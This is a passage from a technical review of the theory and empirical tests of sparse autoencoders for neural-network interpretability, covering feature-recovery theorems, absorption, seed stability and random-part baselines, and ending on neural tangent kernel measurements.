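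But the theorem covers only alternatives that meet the same conditions, which leaves out the kind of splitting that seems most natural. An SAE that replaced "dog" with "dog in a city" and "dog in the country" would probably have two nearly parallel directions, which violates condition 4, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Condition 3 is also demanding. With a million features, each feature must be present in fewer than one in a thousand of any other feature's occurrences, so "mentions Paris" and "mentions France" would violate it. The limit seems to matter in practice, since in simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as this co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt{256}=1/16$.

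### Bias adaptation

A hidden unit in an SAE computes $w^\top x+b$ from an activation vector $x$ and fires if the result is positive, so a lower bias $b$ makes it fire less often. SAEs usually become sparse in one of two other ways. L1 training adds a penalty on the total activity, and TopK training keeps only a fixed number of the most active units for each input. Both have a setting that someone must tune. The method of Chen and colleagues, called Group Bias Adaptation, controls how often each unit fires:

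1. Divide the units into groups and give each group a target firing frequency. The default is ten groups, with targets falling in equal ratios from 10% to 0.1%.
2. Train all the weights, but not the biases, to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. Every 50 steps, record how often each unit fired and the largest value of $w^\top x+b$ it reached.
4. If a unit fired more often than its target, lower its bias by a fraction of that largest value, but not below $-1$.
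5. If a unit fired on fewer than one input in a million, raise its bias by a fraction of its group's average largest value, but not above 0.

Using different targets lets the SAE learn both common features, such as "cat", and rare ones, such as "marmoset". In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, training with a single target found far fewer of the rare features once their frequency fell below 30% of that of the common ones. Training with groups that had different targets still found a fair share of the rare features below 10%.

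### What the recovery theorem requires

The recovery theorem covers a simpler method with a single group and a bias that stays fixed during training. Chen and colleagues justify fixing the bias by assuming that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors. The signal $w^\top x$ then stays approximately Gaussian during training, so a fixed bias gives a fixed firing frequency $p$. They also assume a smooth activation function and an output so small that the units don't affect each other's training.

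The theorem then has three main requirements. All features must occur with similar frequency, up to logarithmic factors. The firing frequency $p$ must be well above $1/d$ and well below both $m/d$ and a second limit, which is never more than $1/\sqrt d$. And the SAE must be very wide. If $s_i$ is the value that feature $i$ reaches in a reasonable share of its occurrences, the number of units $q$ must be at least about

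$$q\;\ge\;d\,e^{\,b^2/(2s_i^2)}\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

Under these conditions, after a fixed number of training steps, every feature has its own unit whose weights point almost exactly in the feature's direction. The probability that this happens, over the random directions, approaches one.

The network must be wide enough that at least one of its random units starts unusually well aligned with feature $i$ and poorly aligned with the others. Because this unit's bias is negative, it fires mostly on inputs that contain feature $i$. Each training step moves its weights towards the average of those inputs, where feature $i$ remains and the other features largely average out.

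For $p=1\%$, the bias is about $-2.33$. If three features of equal strength are active on each input, $s_i^2=\tfrac13$ and the formula requires more than 3,000 units per feature. With 20 such features, it requires more than $10^{23}$. The researchers' simulations needed at most three units per feature. They attribute the difference to the assumption that units train independently. In a real SAE, once one unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other units get no training signal to learn it again.

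The theorem guarantees that every feature has a matching unit. But with thousands of units per feature, most units could be duplicates or match nothing, so a researcher who picks one to study has no guarantee that it matches a feature.

Chen and colleagues also tested their full method on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, training SAEs with 66,000 units on the outputs of three layers. At the same sparsity, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than L1. Since the true features of a language model are unknown, they checked whether three runs with different random seeds found the same directions. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons. Each comparison used only the units that responded most strongly by one of two measures, either the top 0.3% (about 200 units) or the top 0.05% (about 33), so the results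 give little evidence about the rest.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If two SAEs trained on the same activations find different features, at most one of them can have found the complete list of true ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. The features of TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than those of L1 SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

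Such studies usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but the two directions can still be 45° apart.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove when two SAEs of the same size must nearly agree. Both must meet the following conditions:

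- Each SAE reconstructs every input with an error of length at most $\varepsilon$.
- For any two patterns of active units that occur in the data, the directions in the two patterns together are close to perpendicular. More exactly, for every combination $z$ of these directions, the squared length of the result is between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ times $\|z\|^2$, with $\delta<1$.
- For every unit, there are two patterns that have only that unit in common. Any two units also occur in some pair of patterns with no units in common.
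- Within each pattern, the values of the $k$ active units vary in all $k$ dimensions.

The inputs must also be bounded, and the values must be the best possible ones for the units that are active. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then after reordering and changes of sign, each direction $w_i$ in one SAE differs from its partner $w_i'$ in the other by at most

$$\|w_i-w_i'\|\;\le\;\frac{4\sqrt k\,(1+2/\alpha)}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}.$$

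The number $\zeta$ measures how varied the values are within a pattern. A similar bound holds for the values.

The proof follows the example with planes. Each pattern in the first SAE spans a flat $k$-dimensional region, and with enough varied activations in that region, some pattern in the second SAE must span nearly the same one. A single direction is the intersection of two such regions. When Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, with AI assistance, they found their original condition on variety was too weak. They repaired the theorem with the stronger condition listed above, which requires the values to vary in all $k$ dimensions even among inputs that also share a pattern in the second SAE.

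The theorem makes no assumption about how the activations arose, so it can guarantee that SAEs agree with each other but not that they recover the true features. It also requires very accurate SAEs. For inputs of length 1 and $k=40$, the proof works only if the error is below 0.007 on every input, even with the best possible values of $\delta$ and $\zeta$. The researchers' SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a typical error of about 0.4.

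They trained four types of SAE on Pythia and on synthetic data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions. The first number in each table cell is the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs. The second is the overlap between the sets of units active on the same input, where 1 means identical sets.

| Type of SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 |
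| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty for overlapping directions | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 |
| The same, with an encoder that refines its answer in five steps | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.80, 0.38 |

Ordinary TopK was at a disadvantage on the synthetic data because feature values there could be negative. The last type was almost perfectly stable on that data, but it was the least stable on Pythia even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 0.4 is far outside its range, but it does mean a small improvement in reconstruction isn't evidence of more reliable features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations.

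Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still activate different units on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary containing two different pairs of directions in the same plane. Either pair can represent every point in the plane, so one SAE could use the first pair and another the second, and both would reconstruct equally well.

The disagreement between seeds may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each SAE feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Different runs still found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided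 them into different directions, much as in the Gaussian example.

Similar directions may also have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether removing a matched feature changes the output in the same way in both runs. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

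### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what would follow if every activation were a combination of at most $k$ features from a fixed list of $d$, none with a negative value. They also assume that no combination of up to $2k$ feature directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every set of $k$ features occurs together with sufficiently varied values.

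They then compare the true dictionary with any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and avoids near-cancellation. No such dictionary can use fewer than $k$ features per input. One with the same $d$ and $k$ must be the true dictionary, and one with even one fewer direction must use at least $2k$ features on some input.

When $k=1$, the activations lie on $d$ different lines, so a dictionary of $d-1$ directions leaves at least one line uncovered, and points on that line need at least two directions. More generally, if the true features describe every input with 20 at a time, any dictionary with one fewer direction needs at least 40 for some input. The proof links each true feature to the directions in the smaller dictionary needed to build it. If that dictionary never needed $2k$ or more directions for an input, these links would let us pair every true feature with a different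 direction, which is impossible because the dictionary has fewer directions than there are true features.

The theorem doesn't show that a network has such features. When $k$ is at least 2, its condition on variety requires infinitely many different activations for each set of $k$ features, so no finite dataset can meet it. The theorem therefore concerns all the inputs a network could receive, and it requires the activations for all of them to be reproduced exactly.

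A second theorem is closer to practice. It covers SAEs with $q<d$ units whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for their size. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. The SAE recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i\;\ge\;C\sum_{j\ \text{outside the}\ q\ \text{most common}}p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $q$ or $d$. Larger SAEs should thus recover the same common features as smaller ones and add rarer ones. The theorem requires exactly $k$ active features on each input, an SAE with the right $k$, and values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. It also requires that no feature accompanies another in more than a fixed share of its occurrences. That share can be 90%, say, which is much more realistic than the limit of $1/\sqrt d$ in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

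The guarantee covers few features, though. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt q$. For an SAE with $q = 131{,}072$ units, that is about 360 features, multiplied by the unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units:

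- **Features in small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones.** About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist.
- **SAEs trained on different data should share the features common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets. For principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
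- **Large SAEs should recover both broad features and their narrower versions.** On average, recovery of known categories, such as words beginning with "a" and words beginning with "ab", was best at the two largest sizes.

These results are compatible with the 30% found by Paulo and Belrose, who studied a different kind of activation. Also, the theory guarantees recovery of only the most common features, while a wide SAE also contains many rare ones. The comparison with principal components makes it less likely that the datasets matched just because they were similar. But the first two tests would also succeed if SAE training tended to produce the same directions for some reason unrelated to how the network builds its activations. The third test's success is harder to explain that way, because the researchers chose the categories independently of the SAEs.

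### Recovery when the algorithm chooses the inputs

An SAE learns from whatever activations a collection of texts happens to produce. If two features always occur together in those texts, the SAE may have no way to separate them. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, shows how much easier the problem becomes for an algorithm that can choose its own inputs. The object to recover is a function of $m$ inputs,

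$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i(v_i^\top x),$$

where each $v_i$ is an unknown direction of length 1 and each response $\sigma_i$ is an unknown function of one number. In a trained network, $x$ could be the activations at one layer and $g$ an output that later layers compute from them. The algorithm picks any $x$ and receives $g(x)$ with a small error.

Liu assumes that no response is steeper than a limit $L$ and that every two directions differ by at least a minimum angle, counting opposite directions as the same. The algorithm finds, up to sign and a chosen error, every direction whose response differs noticeably from a straight line. It returns no false directions and also reconstructs $g$ within any chosen distance of the origin. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in $m$, $d$, $L$, the chosen distance and the inverses of the minimum angle and the chosen error. The features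 don't have to be sparse, and they can far outnumber the dimensions.

The method uses Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. A response that depends only on $v_i^\top x$ contains only waves running along $v_i$, so it occupies a single line through the origin in the space of possible waves, and $g$ occupies $d$ such lines. The algorithm uses queries to measure how much of $g$ lies in a region of this space, discards nearly empty regions and searches the others more finely.

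This search is possible because the algorithm can choose its inputs. There is strong evidence that no efficient method works in general from random examples alone, even for some functions with a single direction. Choosing the inputs also removes the need to assume anything about their distribution.

Features still cannot be recovered if their responses are linear or quadratic. If the responses are linear, the function is $\sum_i c_i v_i^\top x$, which depends only on the single vector $\sum_i c_iv_i$, so the separate directions have no effect of their own. For squares, the function $x_1^2+x_2^2$ stays the same under every rotation, as does the Gaussian data distribution, so no number of queries could reveal its original axes. Liu's limit on steepness excludes squares because their slope grows without bound. His summary, that features in superposition are identifiable as long as the responses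 are nonlinear, depends on this limit. If a response looks like a square over the normal range of activations, the algorithm may have to query far outside that range, where a trained network's behaviour might mean little.

Liu's algorithm also finds the directions to which the output responds, which may not be the directions that generated the activations, so it would miss a feature that later layers ignore. The algorithm requires $g$ to be a sum of separate responses, but the later layers of a real network combine features in more complicated ways. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) partly addresses this limitation with a query method that recovers the weights of certain multi-layer networks with polynomial activation functions.

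### Comparing the guarantees

Only Chen and colleagues' training theorem and Liu's theorem include a procedure that provably finds the directions. The other results describe any dictionary that fits the data well enough, regardless of how it was found.

| Result | Data model | Sparsity | Access | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, identifiability | Non-negative values, nearly perpendicular directions, very rare co-occurrence | At most $k$ active, $k$ fixed | Given activations | Any rival meeting the same conditions has the same directions, up to splitting |
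| Chen and colleagues, training | The same, with random Gaussian directions and similar frequencies | At most $k$ active, $k$ fixed | Given activations | Every feature gets its own SAE unit, if the SAE is wide enough |
| Nelson and colleagues | No true features assumed; both SAEs fit every input closely and use varied patterns | $k$ units active | Unlimited activations from one distribution | The two SAEs nearly agree |
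| Peng and colleagues, uniqueness | Exact non-negative combinations; every set of $k$ features occurs | At most $k$ active | All possible activations | A smaller exact dictionary needs at least $2k$ features on some input |
| Peng and colleagues, recovery | Non-negative combinations; no feature almost always accompanies another | Exactly $k$ active | Activations from one distribution | An SAE with near-optimal error finds the most common features |
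| Liu | Sum of responses with limited steepness, each to one direction | None required | Chosen inputs, slightly inaccurate outputs | Finds every direction with a clearly nonlinear response |

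## When does a sparse autoencoder fit well but find the wrong features?

An SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly even if none of its directions matches a true feature. Researchers still often judge SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, because the conditions of the recovery theorems are hard to check in a real network.

### What the training objective rewards

In matrix form, an SAE's unit activations are $z=\operatorname{ReLU}(Eh+b)$ and its reconstruction of the activation vector $h$ is $Dz$, with the candidate features as the columns of $D$. L1 training minimises

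$$\mathbb E\Big[\|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big].$$

The columns of $D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns. Neither term of the loss contains the true directions or the true feature values.

The reconstruction error alone says little about the directions. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores four features along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. An SAE with units along these directions rebuilds every activation exactly, but so does one with all four directions rotated by any angle. For any direction $a$ of length 1, the units $a$ and $-a$ together contribute

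$$\operatorname{ReLU}(a^\top h)\,a+\operatorname{ReLU}(-a^\top h)(-a)=(a^\top h)\,a,$$

and two perpendicular pairs add up to $h$.

If features occur one at a time, the penalty favours the true directions over the rotated ones. When one feature is active with value 1, the true directions give a total activation of 1. After a 45° rotation, two units must fire at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41.

The penalty also makes values too small. For one feature with value $f$, $(f-z)^2+\lambda z$ is smallest at $z=f-\lambda/2$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this on a small synthetic model by fixing which units fired and then choosing their best values. For an L1 SAE, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. For a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the average value barely changed.

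### The best solution without a penalty

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE with no penalty and no bias, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. The features are independent and non-negative, and each is zero with probability $S$. Their first theorem gives a closed-form optimum. If the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, and there are at least $d$ units, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error and the recovered values are $\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h)$.

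This is correct for opposite pairs, but it fails for triangles if the SAE has a spare unit. When three features have directions 120° apart and two of them have value 1, an SAE with the true directions reconstructs only half of the activation. An SAE with four units along two perpendicular axes reconstructs all of it, so it fits better despite having the wrong directions.

The second theorem covers the limit of extreme sparsity, $S\to1$. Almost every non-empty input then has a single active feature, so the true directions are optimal whenever no two of them have a positive overlap. For 95% of non-empty inputs to have only one active feature, the average number active must be about 0.1, far fewer than the hundred or more units per activation that SAEs for language models often use.

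Cui and colleagues also state that this optimum is unique when the SAE has exactly $d$ units. The four-feature example above is a counterexample, since every rotation has zero error. In their proof, they work through only the case of two perpendicular features in two dimensions.

When several features are active, an SAE can return the wrong values even if it has learned the true directions. In one of the paper's examples, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. True values of $(0.5,\,1.0,\,0.8)$ produce the activation $(0.5,\,0.2)$, and the SAE returns $(0.5,\,0.2,\,0)$. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but feature 2, which is actually the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1. The paper calls this feature shrinking. No decoder could avoid it here, because the layer stores only the difference between features 2 and 3.

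The SAE partly causes the second example, feature vanishing. With three directions 120° apart, the SAE returns $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$ when the true values are $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.3)$. Subtracting 0.3 from all three true values leaves the activation unchanged, so a decoder that estimated the features jointly could have returned $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0)$ and kept feature 2.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues multiply the error in each activation dimension by a weight, with smaller weights for dimensions that more features share. Their argument starts from the error in the recovered feature values, $e=f-\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h)$. With the true directions, the reconstruction loss minus the loss on the feature values is the average of

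$$e^\top(W^\top W-I)\,e .$$

A diagonal matrix of weights $\Gamma$ changes $W^\top W$ to $W^\top\Gamma^2W$, which can bring the two losses closer together. It can't help with errors that $W$ maps to zero. In the shrinking example, $e=(0,\,0.8,\,0.8)$ and $We=0$, so the difference between the losses is $-1.28$ for any choice of weights.

Since nobody knows how many features share a dimension in a real network, the researchers used variance as a rough guide. On Pythia-160M, they scored each unit by having one language model describe the texts that activate it and another use that description to predict which new texts would. Reweighting raised the average score from about 76% to 80%, with gains in all 12 layers. This score measures how easily a unit can be described, and units with random components can also score well on it.

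### Zero loss and shared units

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow separate encoder and decoder weights. Their theory also covers transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which rebuild several layers at once. For an SAE, they approximate the reconstruction loss by counting only inputs with one active feature:

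$$\sum_{i=1}^d M_i\,\big\|w_i-D\,\sigma(Ew_i)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $M_i$ is larger when feature $i$ is stronger or occurs alone more often. For independent features, the approximation is off by at most $d^2(1-S)^2$ times the largest possible squared error. This bound is useful only if the average number of active features, $d(1-S)$, is well below one.

The approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. Once we fix which features activate which units, it is convex in $D$ for a fixed $E$ and in $E$ for a fixed $D$, but it needn't be convex in both together. For example, $(1-uv)^2$ is convex in $u$ and in $v$ separately, but it is zero along the curve $uv=1$, and its gradient also vanishes at $u=v=0$.

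The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature when it occurs alone, meaning $w_i=D\,\sigma(Ew_i)$ for all $i$. The rotated SAE meets this condition without containing any true feature direction. Tang and colleagues also show an example with four known features in which the SAE's loss is close to zero, but none of its encoder directions match the features.

Training might also stop at a solution with a higher loss. Suppose two perpendicular features share one unit, which outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for either, while a second unit is dead (it never fires). With $M_1=M_2=1$, the loss is 1. This solution is a partial minimum, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss unless the change also alters which features activate each unit.

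The paper incorrectly states that a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every division of the features among the units that some encoder can produce and in which some unit responds to several features. The published proof contains a mistake in the encoder's gradient. If $M_1>M_2$ in the example, improving the encoder and decoder in turn rotates the shared unit towards feature 1 until it barely responds to feature 2, so there is no partial minimum at which it responds to both. Such a minimum does exist for any $M_1$ and $M_2$ if the two directions overlap positively, but it doesn't necessarily trap ordinary training, which changes the encoder and decoder together.

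Tang and colleagues tested a common remedy for dead units on an SAE with 131,072 units for Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the dead units new weights after 5,000 of 30,000 training steps, which lowered the final loss. This fits the idea that training had become stuck, but an SAE with more working units would probably have a lower loss anyway.

### Feature absorption

When features co-occur, the penalty can favour the wrong directions. Let "animal" have direction $(1,0)$ and "dog" have direction $(0,1)$, each with value 1 when active. Every text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so the possible activations are $(1,0)$ for other animals and $(1,1)$ for dogs. Two SAEs with two units each rebuild both exactly:

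| Unit directions | Total activation, other animals | Total activation, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 | $1+1=2$ |
| $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |

The second SAE has a lower loss if dogs ever occur. An ordinary ReLU encoder can implement it, with $z_1=\operatorname{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$ and $z_2=\operatorname{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,h_2)$. Its first unit looks like an "animal" unit but doesn't fire for dogs, because the "dog" unit has absorbed that part of the parent feature.

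TopK doesn't remove this incentive, because the second SAE needs one active unit for dogs instead of two. If the two directions had cosine similarity $c$, the merged unit's penalty would be $\sqrt{2+2c}$, which is lower than the penalty for two separate units unless the directions are parallel. This calculation assumes fixed feature strengths. If the strength of "dog" varied relative to "animal", one merged direction couldn't reconstruct every combination, and the SAE would have to trade accuracy against sparsity.

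When a sparse autoencoder has spare units, the sparsity penalty can also make it merge features that often occur separately. If $k$ perpendicular features with value 1 are active together, the penalty is $k$ when each feature has its own unit, but only $\sqrt k$ when one unit represents the whole combination.

The absorption theorem of Tang and colleagues shows that if some encoder lets one unit respond to every breed of dog, then some encoder and threshold let that unit respond to every breed but one, which gets its own unit. The theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce the second arrangement, but the calculation above gives a reason why it would. According to Bal, a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for large language models and found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't fix it.

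### A benchmark and the anchoring remedy

Tang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark in 768 dimensions with 1,000 known features, each active on 1% of inputs, and trained SAEs with 16,000 units on it. They counted a feature as recovered if the similarity between its direction and some unit's encoder direction exceeded 0.95. Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some units towards feature directions the researcher already knows. They scored recovery only on the features that were not anchors.

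| Method | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU (learned firing thresholds) | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK (fixed average number of active units) | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka (trained at several sparsity levels at once) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |

Anchoring helped a little, mostly where the SAE was already doing well. It requires knowing some of the true directions in advance (100 of the 1,000 in this test). The benchmark doesn't test the theory closely, because an average input has ten active features and the theory assumes about one at most. It also doesn't test absorption, because its features are independent.

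For photographs processed by the image model CLIP, the researchers used the average activation of each object class as a stand-in for a true feature. Anchoring 30 units, which pulls them towards 30 of these averages, raised recovery by a TopK SAE from 0% to 24%. But if the class averages have a large component in common, anchoring would also bring those units closer to the other averages.

A more crowded layer gives much worse results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of units and target sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions, even when a similarity of 0.8 counted as a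 match. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

When some features were much rarer than others, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three methods recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

### SAEs with random parts

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version had fixed random output directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the output directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Within each comparison, the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

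These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 units on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how accurately the single best unit predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing units can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

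The most striking result is from probing, where an SAE with random directions kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. On the description test, the SAE with directions kept near random scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training, so it is hard to conclude much from a gain of a few points from reweighting.

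The paper's summary that these baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because it is based on the best baseline for each measure separately. Across two SAE types, three layers and five baselines, the trained SAE reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality. In two of the three layers, the editing test could show little difference, because an edit that does nothing would score 0.5 and the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

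Training can also move the near-random SAE's directions substantially toward true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any unit being able to reach a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$, but a direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still gain a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a true feature. Chance similarity in this layer is about 0.02. The near-random SAE's success therefore doesn't show that training found nothing. The versions with fully random directions or a random encoder are better controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs.

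### Matching directions that never fire

Bal tested whether a unit with the right direction also responds to the feature, using a toy network that stored 22 of 32 features well in eight dimensions. Bal compared two TopK SAEs with 128 units each, a good one with four active units per input and a deliberately degraded one with 13. For each feature, Bal took the unit with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign, and counted a similarity of at least 0.90 as a match. Bal then presented the feature alone 500 times.

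In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matched units never fired for their feature. In the degraded SAE, this happened for three of 18 matches. Deleting such a unit's activation has no effect, because it is already zero. All five units had a similarity above 0.98 to their matched feature, and the two in the good SAE were above 0.999.

The abstract gives a much higher figure for the degraded SAE, 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 feature-unit pairs, including poor matches. The text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold.

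All five cases arise from features that point in opposite directions. In the toy network, features 1 and 8 are almost exactly opposite. One unit in the good SAE points along feature 1 and always fires for it, but because the comparison ignores sign, the same unit also counts as a near-perfect match for feature 8. A signed comparison would have avoided this false match, so the result is mainly a warning about a common way of scoring recovery, not evidence that a unit pointing the right way usually has no effect.

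Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Only seven concepts had a matching unit, even at a similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven units never fired for its concept. With only seven units, the true share of matching units that never fire for their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

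### Can wrong features still be useful?

An SAE can be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model (adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour) without finding the true features. Among the units that never fired in Bal's test, the one shared by features 1 and 8 can't detect feature 8, but pushing it in the negative direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Steering also worked well in the other four cases. Because a unit that fails at detection can still work for steering, the two uses need separate tests.

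Absorption has similarly mixed effects. In the example, the "animal" unit misses every dog, which would be a serious fault in a monitor that watched one unit for a broad category of harmful request. A probe trained on both units would still detect every animal, since $z_1+z_2/\sqrt2$ equals 1 for all of them. Absorption is harder to work around when removing a feature. Switching off the merged unit to remove "dog" changes the activation from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, which removes "animal" as well.

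Korznikov and colleagues consider a related defence, that groups of units could be meaningful even if single units aren't. When the probe could use the five best units, the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also argue that relying on groups would lose the main attraction of SAEs, which is that people can label and change one unit at a time.

The defence from usefulness seems right but incomplete. Success at a task isn't evidence that the SAE found the network's own features, because SAEs with random parts succeed at some of the same tasks. Judging SAEs by usefulness also means comparing them with simpler methods, and Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which SAEs performed worse than alternatives on practical tasks. Bal adds that the tests need repeating whenever someone retrains the SAE, because a unit's effect is specific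 to one trained copy.

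## How closely do trained networks match the theorems' assumptions?

Theorems about influence functions, probes and feature recovery share the idealized assumptions that layers are very wide, that features are single directions that add up, and that the features active on any one input are few and mostly unrelated. Researchers have measured how far trained networks depart from some of these assumptions, but several of the measurements partly rely on the assumption they are meant to test.

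### How far the kernel moves

In the kernel regime, the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this on a 20-layer ResNet trained on small photographs. They computed the kernel matrix $K_t$ for a set of examples at different times $t$ and compared pairs of times by the kernel distance

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_sK_t^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_sK_s^\top)\,\operatorname{Tr}(K_tK_t^\top)}},$$

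which is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three passes through the data and more slowly after that.

To test whether the change in the kernel mattered, researchers trained the network normally up to some point, then switched to a linear approximation around its current weights. Within three or four passes through the training data, the new kernel outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. After 15% to 45% of the training time, the new kernel did as well as the fully trained network. So a kernel computed from the starting weights describes a much worse model than the trained one, but a kernel from partway through may describe the rest of training fairly well. More recent work, such as *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), still starts from this two-phase picture.

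In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) trained fully connected ReLU networks on text, using the scaling that should produce the kernel regime. The last hidden layer's activation vector moved a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. In theory, this distance should stay about the same as the width $m$ grows, so the typical shift per neuron (the distance divided by $\sqrt m$) should fall by a factor of $\sqrt3$. It rose instead, from 0.049 to 0.061. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, and these are absolute distances, so they don't show how large the movement is relative to the activations.

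### Depth, learning rate and loss

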